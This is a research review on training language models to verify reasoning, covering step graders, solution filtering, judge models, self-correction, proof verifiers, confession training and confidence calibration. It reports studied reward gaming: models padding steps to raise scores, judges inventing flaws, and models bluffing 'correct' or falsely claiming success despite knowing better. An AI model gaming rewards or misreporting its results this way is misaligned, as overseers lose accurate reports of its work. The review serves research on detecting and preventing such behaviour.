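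Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current grader had rated highly, since these revealed the most about its mistakes. When the resulting step grader chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, versus 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

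These two graders had trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large step grader replaced human annotators and labelled the same sets of solutions both step by step and by outcome. Graders trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Outcome labels also worked better when they came from the large grader than from the answer key. Because the large grader could mark down solutions that were right by luck, this result suggests that such solutions do harm as training examples.

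Lightman and colleagues did not use the grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged the solutions only by their final answers. Their results therefore show that step labels help find right answers, but not that the explanations of those answers were sound.

### Filtering solutions by their step scores

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) also had Claude check the reasoning in 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26.28% of the right answers. One solution correctly concludes that it takes two weighings to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. But it starts by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. The two sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so a difference between them proves nothing, and the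 later deductions have no basis.

Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), keeps the ordinary outcome reward but uses a step grader to choose which solutions the model trains on:

1. The model writes more solutions to a problem than it will train on, for example 16 when it will use 8.
2. An answer check separates the right solutions from the wrong ones.
3. A step grader scores every step, and the average becomes the solution's score. Solutions with only one step or with too many steps lose points.
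4. The filter keeps the highest-scoring right solutions and the lowest-scoring wrong ones, in numbers as close to equal as possible.
5. The model trains on these solutions with the outcome reward.

If 10 of the 16 solutions are right, for example, the filter keeps the best four of those and the worst four of the other six. Dropping wrong solutions with good step scores avoids penalizing the model for reasoning that was mostly sound. A variant of the method filters only the right solutions and chooses among the wrong ones at random.

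Among the solutions Claude examined, discarding the lower-scored half of those with right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is useful but far from precise. Out of 1,000 solutions with right answers, 263 would be flawed. The filter would discard 173 of these along with 327 sound ones, leaving 90 flawed solutions among the remaining 500. The flawed share would fall from 26% to 18%.

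The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Outcome reward plus step scores | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, filtering right solutions only | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, filtering right and wrong solutions | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

The full filter raised the 7B model's accuracy by 1.8 points overall, but it rose 6.5 points on one competition test and fell 3.1 on another. On the Llama model, the filter did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone. Filtering also takes more computation, but when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount, PROF still did better on the 7B model.

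Adding the step scores to the reward lowered accuracy for all three models. The models learned to write long, repetitive chains, which raise the average step score. For example, adding ten trivial steps that score 0.95 each to the five-step solution with one bad step would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.90 without fixing the bad step. Under PROF, step scores affect only which solutions the model trains on, so the model has less to gain from writing steps just to raise those scores.

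Claude found flawed reasoning behind 8% of right answers from the model trained with the outcome reward and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. This two-point gap is small, and no human readers checked it. The rate for the untrained model was 26%. Although those solutions came from a different set of problems, the drop to 8% suggests that training on outcomes alone removed most of the flaws. Ye and colleagues also took problems that both trained models had solved and generated continuations from each step of the solutions. Continuations from the PROF model's steps reached the right answer more often on all five tests. This measure has the same limitation as Monte Carlo labels, because a continuation can reach the right answer despite an unjustified step.

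*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned step grader brings back the risk of gaming that exact answer checks had removed, and proposes programmed checks of each step instead. But a programmed check can also reward the wrong thing. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a very small Qwen model, with half a billion weights, for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. It solved 63.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 53.8% for an outcome reward. In a sample of 45 questions, however, only 22% of its chains were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome reward, although the abstract describes its steps as more valid. With so small a sample, this gap could be due to chance. With a mixture of nine parts step reward to one part outcome reward, 60% of chains were valid and the model solved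 61.1% of the problems.

### Flaws that step graders miss

PROF depends on its grader detecting flaws in solutions that end correctly. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested the grader that Ye and colleagues mainly used, along with two other step graders and a model called Jev, which scores whole solutions. They altered sound solutions to mathematics problems to make 1,001 flawed versions that kept the right answer. Some were missing a necessary step or had their steps in random order. Others used circular reasoning or relied on a fact that the researchers had deleted from the question.

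The graders caught 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. Circular arguments were the easiest to catch (74% to 91%) and missing steps the hardest (18% to 49%). Since the graders also rejected 10% to 21% of sound solutions, a detection rate of 18% may be no better than chance.

In one of the problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The flawed solution gives the 40 miles remaining after the first stop and then the answer, 25, without showing the subtraction of 15. Each statement is true, so a grader that pays too little attention to how the steps connect will find nothing wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels make this worse. A capable model that continues from the gap will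 supply the missing subtraction and reach 25, so the incomplete reasoning gets a good label.

General-purpose models have a similar weakness. When they graded the solutions with right answers and planted flaws, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine, caught 83.4%. To test whether the right answer influenced the verdicts, the researchers took solutions that four open models had wrongly approved. They replaced the models' internal activity at the answer with the activity that a wrong answer produces, and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 52% and 86% of the approvals became rejections.

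The planted flaws may differ from the ones models make on their own, and a solution that skips an easy subtraction is arguably just brief. People who graded a set of the school-level problems caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions overall but did little better than chance on missing steps. However, the instructions said to penalise missing steps, and the graders were also weak on other kinds of flaws.

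A high step score is therefore better evidence that the answer is right than that the explanation is sound. PROF's grader caught 67.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 79.3% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 right answers had flawed explanations, a grader with those rates would accept about 70 explanations, about six of them flawed, and reject about 30, more than half of them sound. A flawed explanation that passes does no harm to someone who only needs the answer, but a student who learns the method from it, or an engineer who applies it to a new case, may get the next answer wrong.

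### How often right answers have flawed reasoning

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the share of right answers with invalid reasoning as "extremely low" for every model they tested on 500 competition mathematics problems, whereas Ye and colleagues found a rate of 26%. But when models had to decide which of two replies people would prefer, poor critiques often came with correct verdicts. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-weight judge model.

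They explain the contrast by the number of possible answers. A calculation from *Beyond Correctness* makes this more exact. Let a be the probability that a model reasons soundly and ε the probability that unsound reasoning still ends in the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then

average outcome reward = a + ε(1 − a)

share of right answers with unsound reasoning = ε(1 − a) ÷ [a + ε(1 − a)]

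Suppose a model reasons soundly 60% of the time, and its unsound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε. With two possible verdicts, ε is about 0.5, and 25% of the right answers have unsound reasoning. If the answer is a number that unsound reasoning reaches only once in 100 tries, that share is below 1%. The outcome reward still favours sound reasoning in both cases, since the average reward is 1 for sound reasoning and ε for unsound reasoning, but the incentive is about half as strong when there are two verdicts.

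Luck of this kind can't easily explain a rate of 26% in mathematics. Many of the flaws Claude found probably left the answer unchanged, such as a gap in the argument or a false remark like "2 days in a day". How many of these flaws count depends on the judge. Ye and colleagues asked Claude to look for any flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference. In the 2022 study, the human readers' marks could give a rate of 8% or 32% for the same model, depending on how strictly they were counted. Judges also tend to overlook flaws when the answer is right, so the lower figures may be underestimates.

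The models also differed. The 26% rate comes from a model before reinforcement learning, and after training the rate was 6% to 8%. Ye and colleagues also included problems up to olympiad level, which leave more room for mistakes. For well-trained models on ordinary mathematics problems, a single-digit rate seems more likely than one in four.

The figures for preference verdicts are based on a different standard. A critique counted as poor if it did not match the main points in a human critique, so an accurate but trivial one would also fail. The figures therefore measure agreement with people's reasons as well as the validity of the reasoning.

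### Judge models that give poor reasons for correct verdicts

Developers often use judge models, which compare replies, to supply training rewards in place of human approval, so the judges' faults can spread to other models. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects the reasons these judges give. The researchers broke people's written reasons into separate points and had another model match them one to one with the judge's reasons. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that its reasons match.

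In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human judges preferred reply B. They noted that reply A left out the name, went over the limit and used hashtags, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons covered three of the judges' four points. o3-mini's reasons covered none of them, and instead cited as strengths B's emoji and a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters.

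Training a judge only on whether its verdicts were correct made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on general tasks and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, careful checking gets little more reward than a quick impression, and the judge increasingly relied on surface features.

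The researchers then multiplied the outcome reward by a score for the judge's reasons, so a wrong verdict received no reward and a correct verdict with poor reasons received little. The score is higher when the reasons that match people's reasons come first in the judge's list. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If the judge's first two match, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.50.

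This raised rationale consistency to 0.37 on general tasks, but only to 0.25 on creative writing, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The verdicts also improved. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger of two judges scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after outcome-only training. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

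This reward gives no credit for a sound reason that no annotator mentioned. Even the best of 19 leading models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. Models can also game rewards for reasons, and developers of proof verifiers face the same problem when verifiers invent criticisms. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge rewarded for covering more of the human points padded its critiques with extra points. Under a stricter score, it eventually began repeating the same criticism.

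## Training a model to judge its own answers

If a model could tell when its answer was wrong, it could correct, flag or withhold the answer before anyone relied on it. Two studies in 2023 suggested that models were bad at this, and Joshi and colleagues cited this weakness as a reason to use human feedback. Developers have since begun to train models directly to judge their own answers, mostly in mathematics, where a program or an expert can check whether the model judged correctly.

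### Early failures of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop it as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran it with and without the key.

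| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews, no key | Key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the model never replaces a right answer and gets another guess whenever it is wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, and asking the model to review its answer seems to have pushed it towards another plausible option. The researchers tried rewording the request on two models, but no version produced a gain for either. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

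In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. In one chain, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at step 4. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4 was the best of five models, but it correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

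To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues deleted the wrong step and had the model write a different one and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they deleted a random step. It also made up to 11% of right answers wrong, because reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the model already is. On a task about tracking swapped objects, they calculate that the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

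Both studies used models without today's reasoning training, which often leads a model to recheck its work. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chains of thought of four open reasoning models. The small Qwen3 model recovered within its chain of thought in 43% of school problems and 82% of competition problems. The other three, derived from DeepSeek-R1, rarely did so on the school problems, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though the chain of thought had ended in the wrong one.

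The models did much worse with their own mistakes. When a chain reached a wrong conclusion without any interference, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases, by Phan and colleagues' counts. Tsui had found a similar gap between planted and natural errors. Current reasoning models thus recover from errors better than models from 2023 did, but this doesn't mean they can reliably judge their own answers.

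### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen and colleagues, whose finding that training on problem-solving did little for self-judgement came up at the start, also tried the reverse. They trained models only to judge their own solutions. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model solves a batch of mathematics problems, eight times each.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and labels the solution right or wrong.
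3. A filter removes malformed and overlong solutions, along with every problem that the model failed all eight times.
4. The filter then selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread over many problems.
5. The model sees a problem with one of its solutions and gives a verdict. The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label.

The model received no reward for solving problems, but it became about as good at solving them as a model trained only to solve them, and it used fewer tokens. The table shows averages over six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

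| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion weights | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion weights | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

As with critiques, learning to judge answers probably also gives a model practice at solving problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter chains to better-timed checking. As evidence, they cite a test in which GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7-billion-weight model trained to judge recovered from these mistakes more often than the one trained to solve.

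The equal accuracy is less surprising for the smallest model, because neither kind of training changed its accuracy much. With majority voting, it solved 52.2% of one set of competition problems before training, 54.2% after training to solve problems and 55.2% after training to judge answers. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, with average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes.

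The researchers then had the models judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion weights | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion weights | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge made a large difference for the smallest model, but at 7 billion weights ordinary training did nearly as well (68.8% against 69.5%). Larger models may learn to judge answers without this training, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The scores are plain accuracies, so they may partly reflect each model's tendency to give one verdict more often than the other.

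A more direct test had the smallest model judge its own solutions rather than another model's, and used its verdicts to adjust a majority vote, much like the weighted vote that Joshi and colleagues tried. For the model trained to judge, the verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on one set and from 25.8% to 27.2% on another. For the model trained to solve, they lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% on the first set and from 15.8% to 13.6% on a third. The verdicts of the model trained to judge therefore contained a little useful information.

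### Why the training data needs both verdicts

Step 4 guards against the habit that Llama 2 acquired in the human-feedback study, where it reported an error in almost every chain. Suppose a judge can't tell right solutions from wrong ones and simply returns "wrong" with probability w. If a share q of the solutions is wrong, then

average reward = q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

If a judge ignores the solution and answers "wrong" with probability w, its average reward changes with w at a rate of 2q − 1, where q is the share of solutions that are wrong. In the StrategyQA data, 82.4% of the chains were flawed, so the rate is +0.65. Training on such data pushes w towards 1, and a judge that always answers "wrong" gets an average reward of 0.824. When q is 0.5, the rate is zero and the average reward is 0.5 whatever the value of w, so the judge can increase its reward only by distinguishing right solutions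 from wrong ones. On balanced data, the average reward equals the judge's balanced accuracy.

The proportions of right and wrong solutions also change during training, since a model's solutions to hard problems are mostly wrong at first and mostly right later. Without balancing, the model would favour the verdict "wrong" early in training and "right" later. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on unbalanced data for comparison, so their results don't show how much balancing contributed.

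Even a judge trained on balanced data gives many false alarms when most answers are right. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge correctly classifies 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, only about one in five of the answers it flags as wrong will actually be wrong.

The feedback is one bit per verdict, which shows whether the verdict was right but not where the error lies. A model that rejects the Genie answer on the false ground that someone else voiced the character gets the same reward as one that rejects it because Williams died in 2014. Since the labels come from final answers, the model also gets a reward for approving a solution in which two errors cancel out.

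### Keeping answers that are already right

A model can avoid the damage that Huang and colleagues observed if it revises only the answers it judges wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Double-Checker*. They first prompted two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 to critique their own solutions to competition problems. Although both models had learned to reason at length, the smaller one never produced an informative critique, and the larger one did so in 8.5% of cases.

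The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,730 examples. Some paired a wrong solution with a critique and a corrected solution, and others paired a right solution with a critique confirming that it was right. The second kind trains the model to leave right answers alone, which most training on corrections and critiques doesn't do. When the fine-tuned model solves a problem, it critiques and revises its solution until it finds no more errors or reaches a fixed number of rounds, which was three for the smaller model.

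That model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. Fine-tuning on the same problems without critiques gave 57.1%, so the extra problems alone don't explain the gain. But producing the revised answers took more computation, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from further attempts.

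A later method, *SVR* (2026), addresses the same concern through its reward, which includes a bonus for keeping a correct answer, a larger penalty for changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and a further penalty for confidently approving a wrong answer.

### Judging proofs

An answer key is no help with a mathematical proof, because the conclusion appears in the question and only the reasoning is at issue. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to read proofs. They gathered 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list the problems it found and then give a score:

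score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

A verifier can earn this reward without finding a proof's real flaw. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that gives it 0 but objects only to the fifth step, which is valid, still earns the full reward. The verifier could therefore learn to score proofs accurately while inventing the flaws it reports.

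To close the loophole, mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those ratings by checking whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward was then the score reward multiplied by the second model's rating, so the verifier could lose its reward for inventing a flaw even when its score was right. On proofs outside the training set, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. But the second model produced the ratings used in both training and this evaluation, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what that model rates highly, rather than from better analyses.

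Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested similar ideas in *AdvancedMathBench*, using university-level proofs with expert labels. They started from a general model and added one ingredient at a time. The table shows how each version judged 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Training | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
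| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| More labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 68.3% |
| Sound proofs made by repairing flawed ones | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Eight separate checks must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.2% |

Rewarding the reasons seems to have helped a little, although a gain of a few points on 94 proofs could be chance. The balance of sound and flawed proofs in the training data mattered more. Adding mostly flawed proofs made the verifier reject more proofs of both kinds, and adding about 1,200 sound ones restored its acceptance of sound proofs with little loss in its rejection of flawed ones. The sound proofs also enlarged the training set, but the pattern matches the calculation about balancing.

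General-purpose models from mid-2026 judged a larger set of 888 proofs unevenly. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the sound proofs and rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and rejected only 37.9%. When a rejection counted only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's rejection rate fell to 55.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's to 35.0%. GPT-5.5 therefore rejected some flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues also found that models better at writing proofs usually rejected more flawed ones, but also tended to reject more sound ones.

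### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The model that wrote proofs for Shao and colleagues, called the generator, could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out flaws. But when a prompt asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then trained it to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, with the reward

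R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is 1 − |model's own score − verifier's score|, multiplied by a rating of the analysis. The table's figures apply when this rating is 1.

| Proof and self-assessment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof, declared sound | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Proof with a minor gap, gap admitted | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
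| Proof with a minor gap, declared perfect | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed proof, flaw admitted | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed proof, declared perfect | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |

If the generator can't find a valid proof, it gets a higher reward for acknowledging this than for presenting a flawed proof as correct. But a sound proof earns about four times as much as that acknowledgment, so the generator gets the most reward by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

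The formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a perfect score of 1, the generator's reward is 1.00 if it also scores the proof 1, but only 0.76 if it correctly scores it 0. Training can therefore teach the generator to miss the same flaws as the verifier.

The formula also doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose a proof has probability p of being sound and is otherwise fatally flawed. If the analysis rating is still 1, a self-assigned score of 1 earns 0.24 × p on average, a score of 0 earns 0.24 × (1 − p), and a score of 0.5 always earns 0.12. The best choice is 1 whenever p is above one half. To maximize its reward, the generator should give the same score to a proof that is 55% likely to be sound as to one that is 99% likely.

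### Repeated checking and competition results

The trained generator can use its assessments to revise its work. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They returned each proof to the generator with its self-assessment until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The verifier's scores for the proofs rose as they allowed more attempts. When they chose the proof with the highest self-assigned score for each problem, the chosen proofs also scored above average. The self-assessments therefore helped to distinguish better proofs from worse ones, as judged by the verifier.

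For the hardest contests, the system began with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. A single check can easily miss a subtle flaw. If each check has a 10% chance of catching it, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. More checks don't help if the model never recognises that kind of flaw. And if each check has even a 1% chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, a sound proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time, which is another reason to train the model not to report false flaws.

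Human experts graded the resulting proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The researchers report that when the system failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof, but they give no figures. This would matter more to users than the competition scores, because it would alert them to flawed proofs.

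The contest results are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on the system's own judgement. The system's own verifier supplied the scores for the refinement experiment and for a comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Automatic grades for proofs can be too high. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), averaged grades from another DeepSeek model gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8% on a set of hard proofs, 11.9 points above its rating from human graders. However, the contest results reflect the whole system, including its heavy use of computation, so they don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward.

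### Training models to admit failure

A model may detect an error and still not report it. To address this, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to add a separate confession after the main answer. According to a summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confession is rewarded for its honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task. Admitting to a forbidden shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, adds the scores for the proof and the self-assessment into a single reward. The summary reports that the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour.

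Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reviewer in a small set of additional weights, which stay switched off while the main model produces its answer.

Fine-tuning on simple admissions can also change what a model reports. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. Half of the 770 answers were correct, so always admitting an error would not fit the data. The honesty carried over to very different kinds of admissions, including ones the model was instructed not to make.

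This training mainly affects a model's willingness to admit an error. The researchers supplied the false answers, and GPT-4.1 could probably have answered most of the questions correctly. A model whose weights favour the false claim that Robin Williams is alive can say its Genie answer was true without hiding anything.

When the reward doesn't depend on whether a model admits failure, how often it does so becomes unpredictable. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small Qwen model to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only success. The final models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures.

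The researchers produced this spread by changing only how the computer divided each batch of calculations, which slightly affects rounding. The final admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. The average fell only slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it, so a developer who looked at the average alone would miss the problem. Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, although this lowered the small model's success rate. One training run that produces an honest model is therefore weak evidence that the same training method will produce another.

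### Questions without checkable answers

All the verdict training described so far requires a way to establish which verdicts are right. For many requests, such as open-ended instructions, no exact check exists. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) proposes using learned verification instead. The learned judge's errors then carry over into the reward, which creates the same danger that Wen and colleagues found in human approval.

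Sometimes an automatic checker can check only one of the two verdicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this case with models that judge short programs. One program should compute a term of an arithmetic progression but subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1. A model can prove that this program is buggy by giving an input for which it returns 7 instead of 9. No such test can prove that a program is correct. The model receives a reward of b for every verdict of "correct", without any check, and a reward of r for a verdict of "buggy" with an input that exposes the fault.

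Let p be the chance that the model's proposed input works. On a buggy program, calling it correct earns b, and trying to expose the bug earns p × r on average. The honest verdict pays better only if

p × r ÷ b > 1

For one of the models, p was 0.735 before this training. If the reward for either verdict is 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 and a bluff earns 1, so r must be more than 1.36 times b for honesty to earn more. In the experiments, no run above the threshold ended with a model that mostly bluffed, while most runs well below it did. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high made the models reject correct programs. When p × r ÷ b was 3, the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. On a related logic task, a simple probe could still read the right verdict from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff, so the model still had the information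 but had stopped reporting it.

Some evidence suggests that self-judgement learned in mathematics helps in other subjects. Xu and colleagues trained Double-Checker on mathematics problems, and the smaller model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. Fine-tuning without critiques gave 24.2%. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

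Training can also make a model's reports about itself more accurate without giving it access to the causes of its answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models could predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but it changed from 623 to 622 in at least nine of ten trials. Training made such predictions more accurate, but tests across models suggested that the trained models had become better at predicting behaviour. This is not direct evidence that they had access to the causes of their own answers. A model that judges itself in this way may recognise the kinds of question that models often get wrong but still miss an unusual error of its own.

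Mathematics is also a favourable case because a model can check an answer by redoing the calculation. It can recalculate 12 × 15 to check whether the product is 170, but it has nothing to recalculate when checking whether Robin Williams is alive, and without a search tool it can only use the same weights again. The habit of checking may therefore carry over to other questions that depend on reasoning, and much less to questions of fact. To test this, researchers would have to train a model on verdicts in mathematics and measure its balanced accuracy on its own answers to factual questions. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the GPQA result counts correct answers, not correct verdicts.

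## Training a model to state how confident it is

A model that can only judge an answer right or wrong gives the same verdict of "right" to an answer that is almost certain and to one that is barely more likely right than wrong. A stated probability can distinguish the two. Developers can train a model to state probabilities with the same labels they would use to train verdicts, which record whether each answer was right. The result depends heavily on how the reward combines the stated probability with whether the answer was right.

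### Why a correctness reward encourages confident guessing

Outcome rewards and most benchmarks encourage guessing because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation both reward guessing. They want benchmark developers to change how the tests that dominate leaderboards are scored, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

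The outcome reward also does not depend on the confidence the model states. "Yes, 99% sure" and "yes, 55% sure" get the same reward, so the reward does not correct confidence that is too high. Damani and colleagues tested the model they had trained with a correctness reward on six sets of questions unlike its training data. Its accuracy was about the same as before training (53.9%, compared with 53.3%), but its calibration error had risen from 0.40 to 0.46.

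Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model stated a confidence of about 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of its answers. A reasoning model built on it was right about as often (72.7% against 71.8%) but stated a wider range of confidence levels, and its calibration error was 0.04 instead of 0.13.

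Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the way reasoning models consider alternatives. In one reasoning chain, a model's confidence in the answer "Cleisthenes" fell when it considered "Pericles" and rose again when it rejected that alternative. Calibration got clearly worse when the researchers removed this behaviour from the chains. The count of 33 may need correcting, because the paper reports identical calibration figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every set of questions.

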